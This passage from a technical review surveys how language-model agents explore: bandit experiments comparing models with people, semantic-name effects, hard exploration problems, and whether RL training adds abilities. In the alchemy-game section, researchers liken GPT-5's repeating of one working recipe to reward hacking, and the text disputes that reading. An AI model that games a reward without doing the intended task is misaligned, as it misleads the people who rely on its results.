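The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's success rates in five of the eight environments and on a version of the household tasks that differs from the training data.

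| Environment | Imitation only | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, unfamiliar version | 63.3% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

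Seeing the results of alternative actions seems to matter more than the explanations themselves. In the shopping task, when the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, training on those reasons lowered its success rate from 47.3% to 25.0%. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models on reward in three environments, and those that had learned from the alternatives ultimately performed better than those that had only imitated.

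These results measure success, not exploration. The model tries alternatives during training, but it still learns to take the expert's action. In the two-door example, world modelling would teach it that looking reveals the prize, but the imitation stage would then train it to open a door without looking. Self-reflection might even teach it that looking wastes 0.1 points. The method probably helps most when the agent could have known the right action but misjudged the consequences.

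### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks

An agent that explores well only on tasks like those in its training has learned something much narrower than exploration. Lee and colleagues' theory makes the dependence on training tasks explicit. For tasks with S situations, A actions and H steps per attempt, their bound on regret over K attempts is, apart from logarithmic factors, of order

$$C \, H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK}$$

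The factor C is the largest ratio of any task's frequency in testing to its frequency in training. If a task in testing never occurred in training, C is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply.

In practice, agents have coped with moderate changes between training and test. In Laskin and colleagues' bandit test, the odd-numbered options were better in 95% of training tasks, and the even-numbered options were better in 95% of test tasks. That would make C equal to 19, yet the transformer trained on UCB's histories still did nearly as well as UCB. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on easy games with five options and tested it on hard games with twenty. Its win rate was 48.4%, compared with 34.0% for the original model given a summary of the history.

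Variety in training matters. The agent that learned to experiment on five variables had seen 1,277 patterns of connections. When Lampinen and colleagues reduced these to 428, it did worse on new patterns, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of memorizing the training games. For searches written out in text, Gandhi and colleagues left open whether the skill transfers between subjects.

Language models can apply what they learn about exploration to quite different games, but the best evidence for this comes from training on reward. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and blackjack. The model played each game three times in a row with the same hidden facts, such as the position of the mines, and its reward was the number of times it succeeded.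 A failed first attempt could therefore still increase the reward if it revealed something that helped the model succeed in the second and third.

The researchers then tested the models on navigating an unknown maze and on Mastermind, a code-breaking game, neither of which was in the training. Qwen3-14B matched GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort and did far better than models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The gains grew with model size.

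Lin and colleagues also describe an earlier method closer to imitation, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own low-regret games. The method was tested mainly on bandit problems, so the results show little about transfer to other kinds of task. A direct comparison would train one model on reward and another on a good explorer's histories, using the same five games, then test both on the maze and Mastermind.

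## Comparison with human explorers and the effect of word associations

If language models explore poorly because they copy people, their choices should resemble people's. Researchers can test this by giving people and models the same task. The comparison should describe how each explores as well as how much, because two agents can leave their favourite option equally often for different reasons.

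### Directed and random exploration

Suppose a gambler has played machine A nine times for an average of 6 points and machine B once for 5 points. In directed exploration, the gambler chooses B because they know less about it. In random exploration, the gambler varies their choices regardless of how much they know about each machine, so they sometimes choose B because its average is close to A's. If the play counts were swapped but the averages stayed the same, a directed explorer would no longer have that reason to choose B, while a random explorer would choose it as often as before.

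UCB explores in a directed way, while epsilon-greedy choice explores at random. Thompson sampling combines the two, since its draws are random but vary more for options whose values are more uncertain. Psychologists have found that people also mix directed and random exploration.

In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang and colleagues compared models with people from two earlier experiments. In the stable task, 45 people each played 20 games of ten rounds with two slot machines whose average payouts stayed the same throughout a game. In the shifting task, 31 people played 300 rounds with four machines whose average payouts started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and then drifted.

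The models received the same choices and rewards in text form, and the prompt described each model as "a real human agent". GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 either answered immediately or wrote out their reasoning first. OpenAI's o3-mini ran at low and high reasoning effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with reasoning on and off, while DeepSeek-R1 always reasons.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted the following formula to the choices of each agent:

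$$P(k) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,[Q_k + \varphi S_k + \rho L_k]\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left(\beta\,[Q_i + \varphi S_i + \rho L_i]\right)}$$

P(k) is the probability of choosing machine k, Q_k is its estimated average payout, and S_k is the uncertainty of that estimate. L_k is 1 if the agent chose machine k in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The uncertainty bonus φ measures directed exploration and is positive if the agent prefers machines it knows less about. The parameter ρ measures how strongly the agent tends to repeat its last choice. A low β means that the agent's choices depend little on Q_k, S_k or L_k, which counts as random exploration in this formula.

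Suppose an agent in the stable task gets 5.5 points from machine 1 in the first round. The estimate for machine 1 is now 5.0 with an uncertainty of about 3, while machine 2 still has the starting estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of 10. An agent with the average human values has a 65% probability of trying machine 2 next. The probability is 18% for GPT-4o mini without reasoning and over 99.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

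### Stable and shifting rewards

The table shows the fitted uncertainty bonus and the average regret in both tasks. Regret is per ten-round game in the stable task and per 300-round run in the shifting task.

| Agent | Bonus, stable | Regret, stable | Bonus, shifting | Regret, shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.08 | 11.3 | 0.88 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.26 | 13.5 | −7.98 | 3,599 |
| GPT-4o mini, thinking out loud | 0.11 | 12.7 | −10.46 | 2,473 |
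| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 | 11.0 | −6.06 | 3,686 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | 1.67 | 15.7 | −2.76 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 | 10.9 | −4.42 | 3,089 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 2.55 | 16.6 | −3.46 | 1,678 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 1.20 | 11.9 | −6.56 | 3,064 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 2.56 | 14.1 | −4.19 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 0.36 | 19.7 | −4.19 | 2,551 |
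| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 1.10 | 15.7 | −2.93 | 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.61 | 14.0 | −2.46 | 1,532 |
| UCB | 1.40 | 14.7 | −9.98 | 2,308 |

In the stable task, people preferred the less familiar machine, while the three models that answered immediately slightly avoided it. More reasoning raised the models' bonus for the less familiar machine in all five comparisons, and in four of them it reached or exceeded the human level. DeepSeek-R1's bonus was more than three times the human level.

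Regret is a weak measure of exploration here because the games are so short. The gap between the two machines' mean rewards averages about 11.3 points, so an agent that tries each machine once and then always picks the better one has a regret of about 11.3. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash could match that regret without seeking out the unfamiliar machine. Thinking out loud made both models explore more but raised their regret, because ten rounds left little time to benefit from exploring. When Zhang and colleagues extended the stable task to 300 rounds, the models with the most reasoning had about as little regret as UCB.

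The models without reasoning also had a lower β than people. It was between 0.21 and 0.27 for the three that answered at once, compared with 0.44 for people. Zhang and colleagues describe this as more random exploration. But changing the temperature made no clear difference to the fitted values, so the apparent randomness probably does not come from how the program samples the model's answers. A model may also have regular habits that the formula leaves out, and these would look random in the fit.

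Another formula gives a different view of the same problem. It adds random noise to each machine's average reward and lets the noise shrink as the agent gains experience:

$$\text{score}_i = \bar{x}_i + \frac{\varepsilon_i}{(k_i + 1)^{\alpha}}$$

Here k_i is the number of times the agent has chosen machine i, and ε_i is a random draw. A value of α = 0.5 gives the best balance in the long run. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had values near 0, so their choices varied as much late in the game as at the start. Gemini 2.5 Flash's α rose from 0.29 to 0.39 with reasoning. The value for o3-mini was above 0.5, which indicates that it committed early. Early commitment is compatible with its high uncertainty bonus if it quickly tried the less familiar machine but stopped checking soon afterward.

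In the shifting task, every model had a negative bonus, with or without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to explore in a directed way. However, UCB also has a negative bonus (−9.98), even though it explicitly favors uncertain options. This is probably because the formula for the bonus assumes that the agent accounts for drift in the average rewards. A machine ignored for 100 rounds then counts as highly uncertain, since its average may have changed a lot. UCB treats rewards as stable, so it is less likely to return to that machine. The models' prompt mentioned "uncertain rewards over time" but did not explain that the averages would drift, so the models may also have treated rewards as stable.

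The human value in this task is also somewhat uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues left out the term for repeating the last choice, people's bonus fell to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15, barely distinguishable from zero. The models' values stayed at −2.3 or below. People clearly returned to neglected machines more than the models did, but uncertainty about those machines may not have been the reason.

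Other evidence also suggests that the models were slow to recognize the drift. They chose the machine with the best average so far most often around round 50 and less often after that, as UCB did, while people chose it at a fairly steady rate. Several models nevertheless matched people's total regret without exploring as people do. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, all with reasoning, chose the best-looking machine in 81% to 84% of rounds, compared with 77% for people.

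People also differed from one another more than runs of the same model did. In the stable task, the uncertainty bonus had a standard deviation of 0.85 across people and at most 0.50 across runs of any one model. If a model imitated many different people, we would expect its runs to differ about as much as people do, unless later training had narrowed its behaviour.

### Choosing which goals to pursue

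In a bandit problem, the agent is told what to maximize. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) instead let language models choose their own goals in an alchemy game that 175 people had played in an earlier study. In each round, the player picks one of six potions and tries to make it by choosing ingredients in the right order. A potion with two ingredients has 12 possible recipes, and one with four has 24. The player learns only whether the recipe worked.

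The game starts with 12 practice attempts, two for each potion. The player then has 144 attempts and can choose any potion each time. A surprise test at the end covers all six recipes and two new ones that the player could work out from the others. The human players received no payment for learning the recipes.

The table shows averages over 50 runs per model. GPT-5 ran at minimal reasoning effort. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments to predict people's choices.

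| Agent | Success when free to choose | Success on the six recipes in the test | Chose the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe that worked and kept using it. In its median run, it succeeded in nearly every free attempt but had learned only one of the six recipes in the test. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system earns positive feedback without doing what the designers wanted. But the instructions did not require the model to learn all the recipes. If the goal was to fill the flask, GPT-5 did much better than people. Repeating one recipe instead of looking for others is an exploration failure only if learning more recipes is useful.

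Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour is harder to defend. It strongly preferred the first potion on the list and kept choosing it although its recipes almost always failed. An agent that never repeated a failed recipe would find the right one within 24 attempts, and Claude had 144. Claude's success rate rose to 45% when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, so the wording affected its performance.

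Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. It repeated its last potion and chose easy potions about as often as they did, and like them, it sometimes practised all the recipes in a cycle. However, its performance varied less between runs than people's did, and it learned nearly all the recipes.

When asked to reason step by step, GPT-5 chose the same potion again 98% of the time, even more often than before. The same request lowered this share from 94% to 69% for Qwen3-32B and from 53% to 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Telling the models to act like university students in a psychology study changed little. The text format does not explain all of the differences either. GPT-5.4, which used medium reasoning effort and played through a web page like the human participants, repeated its last potion 84% of the time. In at least half of its runs, almost none of its free attempts succeeded.

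Models sometimes share the human tendency to continue with a first choice after switching has become the better option. In a separate game, the player collects sea animals to fill a net and loses the net's contents by switching to another kind of animal. Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people did, and GPT-5 persisted more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. Centaur switched too often. Molinaro and colleagues note that the data from the original human experiment were public, so Gemini could have learned the human pattern directly.

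### Copying choices and copying writing

These comparisons mostly contradict the prediction that models choose as people do. However, pretraining teaches models to imitate human writing, which often describes choices in too little detail for a reader to reproduce them.

In the alchemy game, for example, people often tested ingredients in the order in which they appeared on the screen: first and second, then first and third, then first and fourth. This saves effort because the player only has to remember the last combination. People did this about 13 times per game on average, while the models' averages ranged from 0.5 to 3.6. Few people would write down such a routine. The models could see their full history, so they might not have needed the routine, but they did not use it more when the researchers cut that history to as few as 12 attempts.

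Centaur tests the copying of choices more directly, because its additional training used people's decisions in experiments. In the alchemy game, it still switched potions more often than people did and learned far fewer recipes. Training on choices from other experiments was evidently not enough to reproduce human exploration in this one. This does not show that imitating choices fails in general, because experiments that let people set their own goals are rare and Centaur may have seen few examples. Centaur also often gave answers that were not among the available options, so the researchers had to ask again.

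The failed prediction therefore counts against the idea that models have inherited people's way of exploring, but not against the idea that they learned from text that leaves out most of the exploring. Comparisons with people can't refute the imitation argument as a whole if similar behaviour supports the first version and different behaviour fits the second. The second version needs its own prediction. Text is full of judgements about which things are good, so a model trained on it should rely on those judgements even when it could easily check them.

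### Options with meaningful names

*Semantic Bandits* tested this by changing only the names of the options in a bandit problem. Three options have average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and the agent makes ten choices. In the main experiment the rewards do not vary, so a single try reveals everything about an option. The names were one of four kinds:

- Random strings such as "f4tjo5", which carry no information.
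- Ranks, namely "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward".
- Adjectives with a good, neutral or bad meaning, such as "excellent", "typical" and "awful".
- Names that call for everyday knowledge, such as a tank top or a flannel shirt for a customer in a cold climate.

Helpful names match the rewards. Misleading names are the same, except that the best and worst options swap names. The problem appeared as a plain bandit task, a choice of fields to plant or a choice of clothes to recommend. Each model played ten games per condition. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, could use at most 150 tokens for reasoning, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had no limit.

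The table shows regret as a share of the highest possible regret. Choosing the worst option every time gives 1, and choosing at random gives 0.5 on average.

| Scenario and names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, random strings | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Bandit, helpful ranks | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Bandit, misleading ranks | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Bandit, helpful adjectives | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
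| Bandit, misleading adjectives | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Clothes, random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Clothes, helpful everyday names | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Clothes, misleading everyday names | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

UCB's regret is 0.15 in every row because it ignores the names. It tries each option once, losing 0, 25 and 50 points, and then stays with the best. The total loss is 75 points out of a possible 500.

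When the options had random strings as names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB and tried all three options in every game, so they were able to explore in this task. When the names were misleading ranks, Qwen tried an average of only 1.7 options in the plain bandit scenario and did worse than random choice. OLMo explored too little even when the names meant nothing, so the names explain only part of its failures.

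Trusting a button labelled "Highest Reward" can be reasonable. Trying the other two options loses 75 points whether or not the names are swapped, while an agent that never checks loses 500 points if they are. Checking is worthwhile if the agent thinks there is more than a 15% chance of a swap, so an agent that is 90% sure of the name does better on average by trusting it. The rank names are therefore a severe test of how strongly a model trusts words, but they may not show whether it explores sensibly.

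The clothes are a better test because their names don't directly indicate the reward. In one game, the customer was in a cold climate, and Gemini had twice earned 25 points from a flannel shirt and had earned 50 from a T-shirt. It had never tried the tank top, which would have earned 75. Gemini mentioned the need to balance exploration with exploitation in its reasoning, but decided the tank top was not worth exploring because it was "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. It then chose the flannel shirt again because flannel ought to suit the climate.

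In this game, the model's prior determined which options it considered worth testing. The warmer shirt earned less than the lighter one, which was evidence that Gemini's assumption about the customer was wrong. Gemini took this as a reason to try flannel again rather than something even lighter.

Task size also mattered for Gemini, whose regret rose from 0.27 to 0.60 with five options and misleading ranks in the plain bandit scenario.

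Warning Qwen that the names might be misleading lowered its regret with misleading ranks in the bandit scenario from 0.79 to 0.47, and adding an instruction to explore lowered it to about 0.25. But the warning and instruction together raised its regret with helpful ranks from 0.00 to about 0.17, because the model now checked options it had been right to avoid. An agent can't know in advance whether the names are helpful or misleading. Helpful names allowed Qwen to beat UCB, which has to try every option whatever its name, and a prior can help much more when there are many options.

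### Why negative rewards led to more exploration

*Semantic Bandits* also changed the average rewards to −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the options stayed the same, so an agent lost just as much by choosing the wrong one, but the models explored far more. With misleading ranks in the bandit scenario, regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 for Qwen, from 0.79 to 0.28 for OLMo, and from 0.27 to 0.18 for Gemini. With misleading everyday names for the clothes, regret fell to 0.46 for Qwen, 0.38 for OLMo and 0.27 for Gemini, still well above UCB's.

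A further test fixed the first choice and its reward, which ranged from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and recorded whether the model then switched to another option. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch when the reward was negative. Gemini did so only with the everyday names for clothes. The size of the reward had no consistent effect in this test, although in the main task Qwen's regret with misleading ranks was only 0.42 when the rewards were 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

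The paper's explanation is that models have learned from text what scores normally look like, so a reward of 25 looks like a success and −25 like a failure, even if each is the best available. This is a reasonable first guess, since the prompt didn't give a range. The models behave much like an agent that expects 0 from every untried option and always picks the highest expected reward. That agent will stay with its first option if the reward is positive. If the reward is negative, it will try every other option before settling.

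The prompt may have encouraged this rule. Its template has a place for an average reward beside every option, including those the model has not tried. If the program filled that place with 0 for untried options, a model that just picked the option with the highest average would also switch after a negative reward, without any expectations learned from text.

### How much the names explain

Models almost certainly learn the associations between words and quality from human text, since it is hard to see where else they would learn that tank tops are unsuitable for cold weather. This is the clearest sign so far that something in the text itself makes models explore less. Any well-informed agent would start with a similar expectation, so the defect is failing to test it when a test is easy. The experiment does not show whether that failure comes from pretraining or from a later stage. It also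 had no human participants, and people might trust a button called "Highest Reward" just as readily.

Another limitation is that *Semantic Bandits* measures exploration by counting how many options a model tries, which does not show whether the model was looking for information or just varying its choices. The paper contrasts this approach with that of Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), whose analysis separates directed exploration, random exploration, repetition and choices based on word associations.

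Misleading associations can't explain early commitment in general. Molinaro and colleagues also ran the alchemy game with invented words in place of the potions and ingredients. GPT-5 still chose the same goal again 99% of the time and Qwen3-32B 87% of the time. Qwen tried every option in the bandit problem when the names were random strings, so meaningless names were enough to make it explore in that task but not in the alchemy game. The bandit prompt included a count of how often the model had tried each option and an instruction to maximize total reward. The alchemy prompt included neither, and either difference could explain the result.

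## Hard exploration problems and training on reward

In a bandit problem, every choice produces a reward, so the agent learns something about an option each time it acts. Many other tasks give a reward only after a long sequence of correct actions. If the agent gets one action wrong, it receives no reward and can't tell which action was the mistake. Reinforcement learning researchers call these tasks hard exploration problems.

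### A lock with 20 steps

Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct turns, each either left or right, and gives no sign of progress. Only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences works, so an agent that turns at random needs about a million attempts on average. An agent that never repeats a sequence needs about half as many. If the lock clicked after each correct turn, the agent would notice each mistake at once and make only about ten.

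Pretraining helps because a language model learns from human text that keys open doors and lamps need power, so it can make a reasonable guess at each step. If the model gives each correct turn a probability of 0.9, a 20-turn attempt succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, and the agent needs only about 8 attempts on average to succeed once.

But some of the guesses may be wrong. If the model gives the correct turn a probability of only 0.1 at three of the steps, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁷ × 0.1³ ≈ 0.00017, and the agent needs about 6,000 attempts. Each additional step like this multiplies the number of attempts by nine. With six such steps, the agent would need over four million attempts and would do better to turn at random.

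These figures apply to an agent that draws each turn from its prior and learns nothing from its failures. An agent that always takes the more likely turn does even worse, since a single misleading step makes it repeat the same wrong sequence forever. An agent that keeps a record of its attempts can do much better by trying the most likely sequence first, then the 20 sequences that differ from it in one turn, then the 190 that differ in two, and so on. With three misleading steps, it opens the lock within 1,351 attempts, and after about 780 on average.

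### Montezuma's Revenge and rewards for novelty

The best-known hard exploration problem is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key, which random button presses almost never achieve. DQN, a DeepMind program that played many Atari games at a human level in 2015, scored zero on this one.

Researchers responded with novelty bonuses, extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the simplest version, the bonus shrinks each time the agent returns to a situation. Another version, random network distillation, trains one neural network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar screens, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus. The reward that Gemma 2 received for each untried button was also a novelty bonus.

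A novelty bonus would not help with the lock as described, because the lock looks the same after a correct turn as after a wrong one. If a new light came on after each correct turn, the bonus would reward each light, and the agent could learn the sequence one turn at a time.

An agent that finds a promising place may still struggle to get back there. Go-Explore, a method from 2019, solves this by keeping an archive of the situations the agent has reached and how it reached them. The agent then returns to a promising one and explores from there. *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (Madotto, Namazifar and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to a game where the player must find a coin in a set of connected rooms. The only reward comes after at least 30 actions. Go-Explore found a 30-step route after about 205,000 interactions with the game. Two agents with a novelty bonus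 needed over 500,000 interactions, and their routes took about 39 and 42 steps.

In a harder set of cooking games, Madotto and colleagues then trained a network to imitate the successful routes, so the demonstrations came from a search instead of from people. The search depended on a program that could return to any earlier situation and a game that supplied a list of valid commands. Without such a list, a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10³⁰ seven-word commands. A pretrained language model removes much of this difficulty because it rarely writes nonsense, but it may still fail to produce the unusual command that a game requires.

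### Why training can't reinforce an untried answer

Training a language model on reward poses the same problem as the lock. A common procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each problem several times. In mathematics, a correct answer typically gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The procedure then compares each reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

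Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0 (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems therefore contribute nothing to the model's training, even though it has the most to learn from them.

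If the model has a 0.9 probability of turning the lock correctly at each of the 20 steps, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 65% of the time. If three of the steps are misleading, only about one group in 750 contains a success, even though the model is still likely to turn the lock correctly at each of the other 17.

*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. The agent was told to focus on a red light bulb and then turn it on. There was no red bulb in the room, so the agent should have searched elsewhere, but it tried to focus on the missing bulb and failed. Further training with GRPO hardly raised its score, because the agent kept making the same mistake.

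### Does training on reward add abilities?

Training on reward makes language models more accurate at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. The answer is relevant to whether such training can remove an exploration defect acquired in pretraining.

Much of the dispute depends on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k also counts problems the model solves only rarely.

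Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.1. Its pass@1 is 10%, but with 64 attempts at each problem it will solve nearly all of them. After training, it always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, so its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 60%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained on reward did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind an original model's correct answers to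 25 problems it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared which questions models solved before and after training on reward, allowing at least 1,024 attempts per question in most comparisons. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 questions it hadn't solved before, but no longer solved 175 that it had. The imbalance was smaller in larger models. A model with 14 billion parameters newly solved 8 questions, no longer solved 23, and solved 2,418 both before and after training.

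Such training can still improve accuracy greatly. On difficult graph-colouring puzzles, it raised the first-attempt accuracy of an earlier version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 12% to 96%, although the model before training also solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, first-attempt accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the original model solved 40% of the puzzles and the trained model solved 30%.

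*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong at temperature 0 before training and right afterward. The original model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. These were fairly easy cases, since its average success rate was already 23.5%. The study also reports that longer training can add modest new abilities.

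### How success narrows a model's choices

If training concentrates a model's probability on a few answers, the model's entropy should fall. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy of an even choice between two tokens is about 0.69. It falls to 0.06 if one token has a probability of 0.99, and to 0 if the model is certain.

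*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which training raises the probability of answers that worked, so the model tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes. Further training then reinforces an even narrower set of answers.

This can happen early. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers eleven models and three training algorithms, without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. In the first twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. A simple formula fits the relation between entropy H and performance R:

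$$R = -a e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the task. As H falls to 0, R rises towards b − a, so a model with no entropy left cannot improve further.

However, this describes particular training runs and is not a general law. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models can keep improving without losing entropy, and that the relation between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task. Wu and colleagues also found models whose entropy per token rose while their final answers became less varied. A model can word its reasoning in many ways and still reach the same answer, and an agent can give different reasons for pressing the same button.

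### Evidence for new abilities

Others argue that earlier studies stopped training too soon or chose problems that pretraining had already covered well. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on reward for much longer than usual. They report that it found strategies the original model could not reach even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% in logic puzzles from prolonged training of the same original model.

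The 1.5-billion-parameter model that gained 48 questions and lost 175 came from the ProRL project. The two findings are compatible because prolonged training made some questions, mostly outside mathematics, solvable within the budget and made a larger number unsolvable within it.

Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many attempts the original model gets, because it has some chance of producing any answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on reward can create new abilities by improving simple skills that the model then combines. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.6. It will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the probability per step to 0.9, the model will solve it about once in eight attempts. The model could already do each step some of the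 time, but it can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with small models whose pretraining they controlled completely. They pretrained the models on arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations. Training on reward never raised pass@128 on problems of that length, but when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, it raised pass@128 on problems longer than those in pretraining, including ones that took 15 to 20. Before training on reward, the models could occasionally solve the 11-to-14-operation problems, so there were some successes to reinforce.

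Pretraining also had to include some examples of each setting. Training on reward failed to transfer the same kind of arithmetic to an unfamiliar story when at most 0.1% of the pretraining examples used that story. It succeeded with 1%, even though those examples needed only two operations each. These experiments did not involve exploration, but a small amount of exploratory behaviour in human text might likewise be enough for later training to build on.

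If a model never solves a problem, a teacher can supply example solutions. Cai and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find problems that a model rarely or never solved. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to a small number of these problems and then on reward, and repeated the process three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary training on reward lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher provided some of the strategies, the gain does not show that training on reward finds new ones unaided. It is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model solves.

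### A few decisive choices

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on reward only makes a model more confident in what it already preferred. If so, sharpening the original model's probabilities, so that it samples its more likely answers more often, could produce the same result. This brought no consistent gain for Qwen3-4B on 120 competition problems.

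They then let the original model write each answer but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of tokens. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%, apparently because that word led it to answer more carefully.

A few tokens can matter this much because everything after them depends on them, as in a lock where the model guesses most steps well and a few badly. The combined system also kept more variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. But the combined system has to run both models at every token, so it is more useful for diagnosis than in practice.

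The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematics, programming or puzzles. An agent that can't start over may benefit more from greater reliability than from a wider range of rare solutions, but it needs an alternative if its preferred approach fails.

### Measuring exploration without a task

Agents trained to complete tasks may not learn to explore their surroundings at all. *Look Before You Leap*, from May 2026, measured this by placing agents in three text environments with no task other than to find out as much as they could in up to 100 steps. The environments were ALFWorld (a household), ScienceWorld, and TextCraft (a crafting game with hidden recipes).

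A program extracted a list of checkpoints from each game's internal data, including places, objects and possible actions, such as opening a particular drawer. Coverage here is the share of these checkpoints that the agent reached or discovered.

The program detected most discoveries by matching the game's text, so no language model had to judge them. An action counted only if it succeeded.

After exploring, each agent wrote a summary of what it had learned. An untrained Qwen3-4B then received the summary and attempted a task in the same environment. The table shows average coverage and how much the summary changed Qwen3-4B's success rate, in percentage points.

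| Explorer | Coverage | Effect of its summary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

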